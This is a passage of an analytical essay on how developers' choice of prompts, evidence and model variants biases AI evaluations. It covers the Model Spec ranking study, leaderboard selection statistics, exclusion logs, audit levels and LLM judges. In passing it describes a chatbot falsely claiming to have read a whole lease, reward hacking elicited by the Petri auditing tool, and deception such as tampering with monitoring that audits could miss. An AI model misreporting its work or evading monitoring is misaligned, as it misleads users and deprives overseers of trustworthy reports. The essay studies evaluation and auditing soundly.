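4. A reasoning model, which OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same four replies by applying the Spec.

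This design tests OpenAI's rules more than its products. Most of the replies were written to simulate opinions about how a chatbot should answer, so people could agree on the best of the four even if ChatGPT would never have written it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its baseline replies predate newer safety work and do not reflect how its latest models behave.

### What the reported agreement supports

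The reported agreement of about 80% was with GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, so people's preferences on these prompts usually matched one model's reading of the Spec. If agreement means putting two replies in the same order, guessing would produce 50%. OpenAI deliberately chose prompts on which the best behaviour is debatable. This part of the selection probably made a favourable result harder to obtain, because people might agree with the Spec more often on routine requests.

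OpenAI's summary that participants "largely agree with the Spec" goes further than this. The ranker had earlier training on human preference data, which OpenAI thinks likely influenced how it interpreted the rules. It may have matched participants partly because it could predict what people like, whatever the rules were. Ranking the replies with the same model but without the Spec would show how much the rules contributed to the 80%, but OpenAI's post gives no such figure. The wording of the Spec probably has some effect, because OpenAI's automated search for better wording selected changes that raised agreement.

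The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If agreement were, say, 85% on the first group and 60% on the second, the average would be 80% with four prompts from the first group for every one from the second, and 72.5% with an even split. Neither mix is correct, since OpenAI did not draw the prompts from real use. The results for each principle are more informative than the average, although GPT-5 Thinking also decided which conversations were relevant to which principle.

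Missing context also makes the disagreements hard to interpret. Participants judged each prompt separately, and OpenAI gives the example of people considering erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. During its internal review, the company weighed risks that the participants' packets did not cover, such as mass political manipulation. It then adopted some proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. Some participants might have agreed with a rejection if they had known the reason for it, but OpenAI did not ask them about its final proposals, so the number who would have agreed is unknown.

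### Whose criteria counted

Hitzig and colleagues' CoVal data make it possible to check how much weight OpenAI's own criteria carried. Several participants rated each of the six ready-made criteria for a prompt, but only its author rated a criterion that someone added. In the full version of the CoVal score, a criterion's weight is:

$$\text{weight} = \text{average rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

Here n is the number of people who rated the criterion. Each prompt had about 17 participants, and with 16 raters the second factor is 2. A criterion that one person wrote can have a weight of at most 10, the top of the rating scale. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated outweighs it if its average rating is above 5.

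Giving more weight to criteria that more people have rated is reasonable, because one person's rating is weak evidence of what others think. However, OpenAI chose which criteria would get more ratings. If every participant shared a concern that nobody at OpenAI had thought of, it could enter the data only as separate comments from individuals. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have anchored participants' answers or missed concerns specific to a prompt.

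The short version of the criteria also hides some disagreements. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a criterion against moral or religious commentary and another in favour of explaining the Islamic context. Neither appears in the short list, which keeps only compatible criteria. OpenAI released both lists, so readers can find the disagreement and weigh the criteria differently, though they still have no way to learn how participants would have judged prompts that participants never saw.

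To check that the criteria captured real preferences, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new sets of replies to 140 of the prompts. The test was demanding because each set consisted of the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewritten versions of it. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60% of the time. The scores ordered about three-quarters of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking.

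Hitzig and colleagues also scored several GPT-5 models and concluded that the models "largely concord" with the crowd's preferences. On the short list, this meant generally meeting two of the four criteria for a prompt. A press release could describe this result as broad agreement or as meeting half of what people asked for.

### When outsiders choose the questions

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how Americans perceive the political slant of AI answers, using questions that no developer had chosen. As Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, the researchers put 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. They also added some prompts that respondents suggested. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard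 shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers and made 180,126 evaluations.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's.

This result and OpenAI's finding that people agreed with its principles on objectivity can both be true. OpenAI's participants showed which replies they preferred, and the ranker judged which replies fitted the rules, while the respondents in Westwood and his colleagues' study judged what the models actually wrote. People can approve of a rule that a model does not follow, so agreement with a developer's written rules is weak evidence about its model's behaviour.

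The two studies also differed in their participants, replies and rating questions, so the contrast between them does not show how much a developer's choice of prompts changes the verdict. Neither study ran a direct test, which would take one model, have its developer choose some packets and an independent group choose others, and assign lay raters to them at random.

Outsiders' choices of material also affect the result. Westwood and his colleagues picked contentious questions, and people from both parties perceived a left-leaning slant on all but twelve of them. Had the researchers used only those twelve, they would have reported a milder slant. Hall acknowledges that people may perceive a factually correct answer as slanted. The researchers plan to study questions with clear facts, where perceived neutrality would be a worse guide to quality.

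Their results also depended on the models' settings. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant and rated the answers as better. A developer could therefore improve a panel's ratings by adding one instruction for the evaluation and leaving it out of the product. The choice of version matters too. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later round in 2025, xAI's Grok had the strongest perceived left-leaning slant of the major models.

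In the same essay, Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published studies of political bias in which their own models scored the answers. Hall objects that a biased model may not detect its own bias, and that models' ratings often differ from Americans' ratings. He discloses that Meta, a competitor of both companies, pays him for advice on unrelated matters. His alternative is to survey people, but he told Harrison that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly.

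### Testing many models and publishing one

Visitors to Arena write the prompts, but developers choose which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images before it released its Llama 4 models. A developer could see the scores of its private variants and make only the best one public.

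Testing several variants and publishing the highest score can raise the published score in two ways. If the variants really differ, the developer finds the one that visitors like most. Because the scores are noisy, luck is also likely to have raised the highest one.

To isolate the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one benefits from the noise.

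The two sides disagree much more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated the best score among many variants and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much variation they assumed. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the Singh simulation combined luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

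A rough calculation suggests that LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck alone is closer. The Aya scores had margins of error of about ±20 points. If errors are normally distributed, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes shrink the margin, which explains why LMArena's figure is lower. An advantage of 10 or 20 points is small but can be enough to pass several competitors, as the two Aya copies showed.

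Fresh votes can remove this advantage, because nobody used them to pick the winner. Under the policy Arena published in April 2026, a model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The developer still receives its private results and may withdraw a variant early. Readers cannot tell from the final score how many variants did worse.

Fresh, sincere votes can also be poor evidence about the model people will use if visitors judged a different version. Meta listed a version of Llama 4 on LMArena that it had customised to appeal to human raters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena then added the public version to the site.

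The fairness of private testing is also disputed. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could run such tests. LMArena says that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could submit variants, subject to capacity. Several of Singh's colleagues on the study work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI.

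### How many hidden variants could explain a lead

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many variants a developer could have tried before its lead over a particular rival stopped being statistically convincing.

They measure the lead in standard errors, the typical size of the random error in the gap between two scores. They then assume that all k variants are exactly as good as the rival. Of all the cases in which no variant is truly better, this one makes a lucky lead most likely. The probability that the best variant leads by more than c standard errors is:

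$$P(\text{best lead} > c) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{c - \sqrt{r}\,G}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right]$$

G is the luck that all the variants share, for example because the test happened to contain questions that suit them. The correlation r measures how closely their leads rise and fall together. Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value, and 𝔼 averages over all values of G. The bracketed term is the probability that all k variants stay below c, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one exceeds c.

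Trying more variants adds little if they are nearly identical, because they succeed and fail together. Less similar variants give the developer more separate chances of a lucky score. The table shows the lead needed at the usual 5% threshold when a developer tries 27 variants. In the table, the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, so r equals the correlation between the variants' own scores.

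| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| One variant, no selection | 1.64 | 1 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| Unknown (most cautious correction) | 2.90 | 27 |

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their accuracy on six automated tests. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Only three leads passed the 5% threshold, even assuming that the developer had tried only one model. With 27 hidden variants and a correlation of 0.56, the method did not support two of these leads and could not assess the third, though the third passed the most cautious correction. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every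 correction.

Hidden selection therefore matters only for the few leads that are not already doubtful because of ordinary uncertainty. The top model on the first leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. Its lead would survive 27 hidden variants only if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates. Outsiders cannot check this correlation because they never see the hidden variants. Even when Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model themselves, the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.92 depending on how they calculated it.

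These results come from automated tests, so the share of unsupported leads may differ on a leaderboard that uses human votes. Yang and Chen took the number 27 from Meta's tests on Arena and do not claim that anyone hid 27 variants on the leaderboard they examined. Their guarantee also requires the developer to fix its set of variants before seeing any results. Developers who test on Arena may not do this, because LMArena shared conversations from private tests with them under its September 2025 policy to help them improve their models.

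### Why developers choose the material

Developers have practical reasons for selecting what people see, besides privacy, safety and cost. OpenAI wanted detailed reactions to specific cases so that it could compare them with its own reasoning, and it might not have got them by asking people to comment on a long document. Without some selection, participants may not know what to do.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an earlier project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which 1,002 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot and could propose their own. The organisers started with 21 statements, seven of which came directly from ideas in Anthropic's existing rules. In pilots without starting statements, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. Huang and colleagues think the starting set is unlikely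 to have changed the outcome much, since 275 statements remained after moderation and only early voters were especially likely to see the original 21.

The organisers also removed statements that they considered duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant. They judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. This technical reason was sensible at the time, but the removal left out a question about values that has since become practical, and the public's view of it would now be useful. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) opens with an imagined case in which Anthropic's Claude discovers that a manufacturer is falsifying groundwater reports and might alert the regulator.

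A developer may have good reasons for selecting material, but they don't justify keeping the selection rule secret. The developer can publish how it chose the prompts and how many it rejected, even when it can't publish the prompts themselves, and an auditor with access to the full record could check that account.

### Who would choose the cases in two proposals

Darmon and Reed propose that each developer set up an internal court to interpret the rules it has written for its models. Cases would come from users, who could press a button to flag a reply, or from the model itself when it was unsure how to apply a rule. An AI system would look for cases that involve unclear or conflicting rules and affect many users, and might require a minimum number of users to have flagged the same issue. Five to seven full-time employees of the developer would then decide which cases to hear. Members of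 the public could submit written arguments, and the court would publish its reasons.

Users would supply stranger and more varied cases than a developer's small team could invent, but they can flag only what they notice. The woman who asked about her lease would have no reason to flag the chatbot's false claim to have read it all unless she later found the fee. Requiring a minimum number of flags would also exclude serious failures that few people experience. A version of the developer's own model would then filter complaints about the model's behaviour, and the developer's staff would make the final selection. The public could comment only on the cases the staff selected.

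Darmon and Reed want to keep the court inside the company because its members need technical knowledge and because only the developer can retrain the model to follow their rulings. The second reason explains why the developer must carry out the rulings, but not why its employees must choose the cases. Darmon and Reed are open to adding outsiders later, including members whom users elect. They also expect the judges to investigate cases themselves, without opposing parties, so there might be no opponent to point out a log that the judges overlooked.

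Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, propose taking the choice of material away from developers. To help governments choose which models to buy, they would measure "public reasoning fidelity", or how closely a model's decisions and reasons match those of a representative public panel. A federal commission would appoint committees for subjects such as policing and the courts. Each committee would write hypothetical cases, assemble the facts and competing arguments for each, and keep the cases sealed until the test so that developers could not train their models on them. A panel drawn by lot and the models would then decide the cases using the same material, and the committee would compare their answers.

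The lottery makes it hard for anyone to fill the panel with supporters, but a committee could still influence the panel through what it puts in the packet. Frazier and Reddie admit that on highly technical subjects, the score would partly measure how closely a model follows the committee's framing. They propose limiting political control of the commission by capping each party's share of the seats, staggering six-year terms and allowing removal only for cause. These rules would protect against a government that wanted a particular result, but not against an omission from the packet that experts from both parties considered reasonable.

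Giving the panel and the model identical packets makes the comparison fair but limits what it can show. If the committee leaves out an important fact, both may reach the same wrong conclusion, and the model will still get a high score. A model could also match the panel closely when the committee supplies the facts and then do badly in a government office, where it would have to find them itself.

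## How to control the packet and measure its effect

Raters cannot object to an omission they don't know about, so the best time to prevent omissions is when selecting cases, collecting evidence and deciding what raters see first. There are safeguards for each of these steps. Some come from courts, forensic laboratories and citizens' juries, which also have to decide what to show people who will give a verdict.

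### Drawing the cases

If an outsider picks conversations at random from the full record, the developer cannot influence which cases are chosen. However, a random sample often misses rare faults, such as the chatbot's false claims about its own work.

Stratified sampling deals with this. The outsider splits the record into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by the size of the groups. Suppose she draws twenty conversations from the 2% in which the chatbot makes a claim about its own work, and twenty from the other 98%. A quarter of the claims are false, so she can expect to find five, and the chance that she finds none is only 0.3%, compared with 82% for the random forty in the earlier example. If she does find five, her estimate of the share of all conversations with a false claim is:

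$$0.02 \times \frac{5}{20} + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.005$$

The estimate is 0.5%, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for an estimate from forty conversations drawn at random from the whole record.

The panel sees false claims in five of its forty conversations, 25 times the true rate. If it gives one overall impression of the chatbot, it will probably be too harsh. The organiser therefore has to collect a separate verdict on each conversation and apply the weights afterwards.

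Both methods need a complete record, because an outsider can't sample conversations that the developer deleted or never logged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside auditors for leading AI companies and warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. For the most demanding audits, it recommends random sampling of logs and an account of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal undisclosed systems.

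### Fixing the rule in advance

A random draw is of little use if the developer can repeat it until the result looks good. In the earlier example, a random set of model A's transcripts had a 36% chance of being clean. A developer that drew five such sets would get at least one clean set 89% of the time, and could truthfully describe it as random.

To prevent this, the organiser publishes the selection rule before anyone draws a case. The rule should state the model version, the dates, the groups and their sizes, and the documents that go with every case. It should also name a source of randomness that nobody controls, such as the numbers in a later public lottery. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, the measures and the criteria for success in the same way.

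Medicine provides some evidence that committing in advance matters. In 2015 Kaplan and Irvin examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Of 25 published later, when researchers were registering that measure beforehand, only two did. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

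A rule fixed in advance can still favour the developer, just as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example gains by choosing the investigation even though he must report its result. Critics therefore need a chance to comment on the rule before the draw. The curator will also have to depart from the rule when problems arise that it doesn't cover, such as a conversation full of medical details.

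### Recording what was left out

An exclusion log lists every item the curator removed, with the reason and the name of whoever decided. Even the number of removed items is useful, because it shows how much the exclusions could have changed the result. Suppose an outsider draws fifty conversations, the curator removes ten, and the panel judges the chatbot honest in 38 of the remaining forty, or 95%. If the panel had seen the other ten, the result could have been anything from 76% (38 of 50) to 96% (48 of 50). An auditor who reads the ten can narrow that range without showing them to the panel.

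The curator also needs a test for what may be left out. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the dangers of admitting it substantially outweigh its value as proof. Those dangers include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury and wasting time. Under this rule, a judge can't exclude evidence when the dangers only slightly outweigh its value.

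In the lease case, the user might later have sent the chatbot a furious, insulting message. A curator could reasonably cut it, because it would inflame raters and be weak evidence of what the chatbot read. The message from the file reader is confusing, but it settles whether the chatbot was dishonest, so it should stay, with an explanation. Removing a prejudicial item is safer than telling raters to disregard it, since mock jurors told to disregard the illegal phone tap still gave it some weight. But the test requires judgement, and a developer applying it to its own packet could exclude any damaging log by calling it confusing. In court, a judge with no stake in the outcome applies the test after hearing both sides.

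American criminal law also requires the prosecution, which holds the file, to disclose certain evidence to the defence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a crime but said his companion had done the killing. According to FindLaw, the prosecution had a statement in which the companion admitted to the murder, and did not tell Brady's lawyer about it. The Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence from a defendant who has asked for it violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment. This applies whether the prosecution acted in good or bad faith, according to TMCEC's *Brady v. Maryland* (2023), a summary for Texas municipal courts.

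A similar duty would require developers to hand over anything in their records that could lead raters to the opposite verdict, including the log showing that the chatbot opened twenty pages. Nobody would have to prove that the developer meant to mislead. Developers should have to do this without being asked, because an outsider can't request a log she doesn't know exists.

In court, the duty to disclose favourable evidence has often failed innocent defendants. The National Registry of Exonerations reported in 2020 that officials had concealed such evidence in 44% of the 2,400 American exonerations it studied. The registry covers only people who were convicted and later cleared, so this figure doesn't measure how often prosecutors break the rule. One weakness of the rule is that the prosecution decides which evidence is material, and the defence may never learn what was withheld. In later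 cases, the Supreme Court defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. Prosecutors must estimate that probability before a trial they hope to win.

A developer would face the same conflict of interest, so an outsider should inspect the file as well. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditing standards in other fields already provide. Auditors would then be suspicious when a company withholds information. The disclosure argument depends on such suspicion, but people in experiments often failed to show it.

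### Letting a critic add to the packet

A counter-packet addresses evidence selection by including material that a critic selects from the same record. The debate experiments suggest that the passages an opponent finds help judges more than the opponent's commentary does.

Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives the opposing party in court a narrow version of this right. Under the text in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), when one side presents all or part of a statement, the opponent can insist that the jury immediately hear the rest, or a related statement, if fairness calls for it. The opponent doesn't have to wait for their own turn to present evidence, when jurors may already have built a story around the excerpt.

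The current version of the rule took effect on 1 December 2023. Before then, courts disagreed about whether a party could quote part of a statement and block the rest as hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The amendment removed this objection and extended the rule to spoken statements that nobody recorded (John Marshall Law School, 2023). Not every state has adopted these changes. Pennsylvania's rule still covers only written or recorded statements and does not mention hearsay (Pennsylvania Courts, *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements*, 2025).

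Capra and Richter (2020) argue that courts are right to require completion only when the first excerpt creates a distorted impression and the rest is needed to correct it. Writing before the amendment, they found that courts had applied the rule inconsistently and unfairly. Their evidence comes from court decisions, so it doesn't show how often completion changes a verdict.

The narrow threshold would work well for packets. If the developer includes the chatbot's statement that it read the whole lease, a critic could insist on adding the page count from the log and the text of page 41, but not sixty unrelated complaints. This limit keeps the packet short and excludes weak additions, which can increase confidence in the side they argue against.

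However, completion applies only to cases already in the packet. If none of them involves reading a document, the critic has nothing to complete, so he needs a separate right to add cases. He also needs access to the record, because a critic who has seen only the conversation will not know that there is a page count to ask for.

### Panels that check briefing material

A citizens' jury brings together members of the public, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and make recommendations. Its organisers curate that evidence by writing the briefing material and choosing the expert witnesses. Some appoint an oversight panel of outsiders to read the question, the briefing and the witnesses' presentations before the jurors do and point out anything one-sided, unclear or leading.

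Such panels can fix imbalances that a well-informed reader would notice. They are most useful if their members disagree about the issue, because people who share the organiser's assumptions will probably accept the same omissions. Organisers can also ask jurors afterwards whether the material seemed biased, but jurors can't report that something is missing if they've never heard of it. Organisers could test the effect of the checking directly by giving some juries the checked briefing and others the first draft, then comparing their recommendations.

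Even a balanced briefing may address too narrow a question. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury that the researchers helped to run, in which about twenty Brussels residents considered an AI system that would distribute electricity during shortages. A hired organiser recruited the expert witnesses, and the researchers agreed on the witnesses, the scenario and the question. The researchers concluded that the process gave jurors a voice, but limited their say in defining the problem and risked endorsing the technology.

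An oversight panel would not have solved this if it checked only whether the briefing was fair to both sides of the set question. It would also have to review the question itself. In the case of the honesty panel, the overseers might ask why the form has raters compare the chatbot with a rival instead of judging whether people can rely on the chatbot.

### Releasing context in stages

Some context is necessary for the final judgement but can bias an earlier one. A forensic analyst, for example, needs a suspect's DNA profile to compare it with a trace from a crime scene, but if she already knows the profile, she may read an ambiguous trace in a way that fits it. In 2008 Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, in which the analyst interprets the trace and records her reading before she sees the suspect's profile. Someone else holds the other information and gives it to the analyst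 only when she needs it.

A small experiment shows why this might help. In 2006 Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They led each examiner to believe that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had made a false match. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, and a fourth could not decide. The experiment supports keeping such information from examiners, but it did not test the staged procedure itself.

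A rating form could work the same way:

1. The rater reads the question and the chatbot's answer, and scores its honesty.
2. She sees the lease and scores the answer again.
3. She sees the log, including the file reader's message, and gives a final score.

The organiser keeps all three scores. If the average falls from 4.5 to 3.8 with the lease and to 2.9 with the log, readers can see how much each document lowered the score and what a developer would have gained by leaving it out.

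Staging can also create a bias. Raters may stay close to their first score to appear consistent, and in the experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, asking for a rating halfway through changed the final one. To check for this, the organiser can show a random group of raters everything at once. If that group's average is 2.5 and the staged group's final average is 2.9, the early scores probably kept the later ones higher. Someone also has to choose the order, and an answer may make no sense without some of the context. For the question about coffee, for example, raters need information about the user from the start.

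### Estimating variation between packets

Even with all these safeguards, the curator still has some influence. The organiser can't measure that influence with a single packet, however many people rate it, and needs to assign raters at random to several packets about the same model.

Suppose there are K packets, with R raters for each, and each rater sees only one packet. Let s_p be the standard deviation of the packets' true averages, which measures how far apart they are, and s_r the standard deviation of ratings within a packet. The variance of the overall mean is:

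$$\text{variance} = \frac{s_p^2}{K} + \frac{s_r^2}{KR}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding raters reduces only the second term. The table shows different ways to allocate 200 ratings on a five-point scale when s_p is 0.5 and s_r is 1.

| Packets | Raters per packet | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.17 |
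| 40 | 5 | 0.11 |

With one packet, the standard error would stay at 0.50 even with a million raters. An organiser who ignored variation between packets would calculate it as 0.07 for 200 raters, about a seventh of the correct value.

Preparing packets costs money, so forty may be too many. If a packet costs c_p to prepare and a rating costs c_r, the most efficient number of raters per packet is:

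$$R = \frac{s_r}{s_p}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

If preparing a packet costs as much as 25 ratings, this gives ten raters per packet. The organiser should then spend any extra money on more packets.

The organiser won't know s_p beforehand but can estimate it from the results. The packets' observed averages differ partly because of the packets and partly because different people rated them, so

$$s_p^2 \approx \text{variance of the packet averages} - \frac{s_r^2}{R}$$

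If 20 raters see each of ten packets, s_r is 1, and the packet averages have a variance of 0.30, then s_p² is about 0.30 − 1²/20 = 0.25 and s_p is about 0.5. This estimate is rough because there are only ten packets. If the packet averages are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for s_p runs from about 0.3 to 1.0.

### Bias that all the packets share

The formula treats the differences between packets as random, so packets that raise ratings and packets that lower them tend to cancel out. They won't cancel if every packet has the same fault. If the developer withholds the action log from all ten packets and this raises each packet's average by 0.4, the overall mean will also be 0.4 too high. Using a hundred packets would reduce the standard error but not this bias. The packets' averages might also agree closely, which readers could mistake for a sign of accuracy.

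To detect a shared bias, the organiser has to change whatever the packets have in common. One way is to have the developer prepare ten packets and an outsider prepare another ten. With 20 raters each and the same s_p and s_r as before, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.24, so it would have to be about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The comparison is more precise if the conversations stay the same and only the evidence attached to them changes, because differences between conversations then don't affect the result.

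The organiser can also vary case selection and evidence selection separately. Suppose the average honesty ratings are as follows.

| | Developer attaches the evidence | Outsider attaches the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer picks the conversations** | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| **Outsider picks the conversations** | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Replacing only the developer's evidence lowers the rating by 0.2, and replacing only its conversations lowers it by 0.4. Replacing both lowers it by 1.2. This could happen if the developer picked conversations that were consistent with the log. An evaluator who tested each choice separately and added the results would find a drop of 0.6, half of the combined effect.

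The comparison measures the difference between two curators, and the outsider's packets may be biased too. An advocacy group might attach every log that embarrasses the developer and leave out the file reader's message. The comparison also cannot detect the effect of a document that neither curator had.

### Access to models and records

Outsiders can prepare a separate set of packets only if they can run the model and read the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, each with more access than the last. They wrote about safety and security, but their levels also indicate how much selection an outsider could detect.

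| Level | What auditors work from | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of querying several versions of a model, and the company's own statements | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months of work with samples of logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Cherry-picked evaluation results | Problems in systems and records they did not sample |
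| 3 | Several years of full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with surprise inspections | Selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so a company that supplied forty flattering conversations as "typical" might well go unchallenged. At the second level, auditors can repeat some of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one people use.

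An audit would be expensive for a lay panel. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second at least $1 million, and the others several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable and the fourth infeasible. An auditor who only drew the cases and read the exclusion log would presumably cost much less, but could not rule out a second set of records.

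Auditors may also depend on the company they audit. Even if their fee doesn't depend on the verdict, they may fear losing future work or access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors that don't rely on the audited company.

Evaluators need to control more than the questions to be independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and recorded who designed each one and who controlled the computing power, funding and access to models. When African researchers led the design but others controlled those resources, the researchers had partial independence at best. Only the two projects in which African researchers controlled both the design and the resources reached a high level of independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge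 that their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, which makes this result partly true by definition.

Three joint tests by national AI safety institutes had a similar division of work. In the third, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the institutes in charge supplied the scoring tools and, according to the published reports, ran the tasks. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenyan staff had done the Kiswahili translation and annotation. The reports don't show whether Kenya chose this role or had no alternative.

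For the honesty panel, if an outsider writes forty prompts and sends them to the developer, the developer can still choose which answers to return. It can hide most of the misleading ones this way, as in the earlier example of a developer that shows the best of three answers. The outsider needs to run the public version of the model herself, and to be free to repeat the test and publish the result.

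### Using AI models to prepare or check packets

A model can read a million conversations, which no outsider has time to do. It could group them for stratified sampling, search for evidence that contradicts an answer, or compare a packet with the full record. GPT-6 Astra did well at a similar task in Yang and colleagues' test of agents' reports. But a model's result also depends on the packet it is given, as three papers from 2026 show.

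In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had models answer a question, read replies from six invented people, and answer again. Other models then rated the same final answer from 1 to 5, both with and without seeing the six replies. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when it saw the replies and all six were right, and lower ratings when it saw them and all six were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. An organiser could therefore raise or lower the scores by choosing a different judge.

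Relevant context made the judges much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without seeing the correct answer, the four smaller models rated right answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. When they could see it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge should rate an answer without the context and then again with it, and that evaluators should report what each judge saw. Most of their judges were small models, so stronger ones may give steadier ratings.

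Newer models can also be sensitive to context when they act as auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation to provoke a behaviour in a target model and other models score the exchange. The scoring models rated each exchange from 1 to 10 for reward hacking, in which a coding agent uses an unintended workaround to finish an impossible task.

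When the auditor received a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one auditor-target pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings already scored too low to fall further. When the auditor received transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of a related benchmark, which the researchers had included with the transcripts to explain them.

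Each of these scores depends on the situations the auditor thought to create, so none is the model's true rate of reward hacking. The researchers found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, and the rise disappeared when they described reward hacking differently. Still, a developer would have a good reason to supply a codebase, and doing so could lower its model's score. An outsider should choose what the auditor receives and run the audit with several sets of material.

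Models can also ignore one side of the evidence they are given. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims with evidence both for and against, and instructions to label such cases "conflicting". A panel of three models still chose one side in 18.7% of 150 cases. Four newer models, tested individually, did so in 21% to 48%. When Xu removed the detailed instructions and only named the possible labels, the newer models' rates rose to between 59% and 64%. The three-model panel also chose a side in 6 of 35 cases where the evidence was insufficient. Xu took the correct labels from existing datasets and did not have people confirm them.

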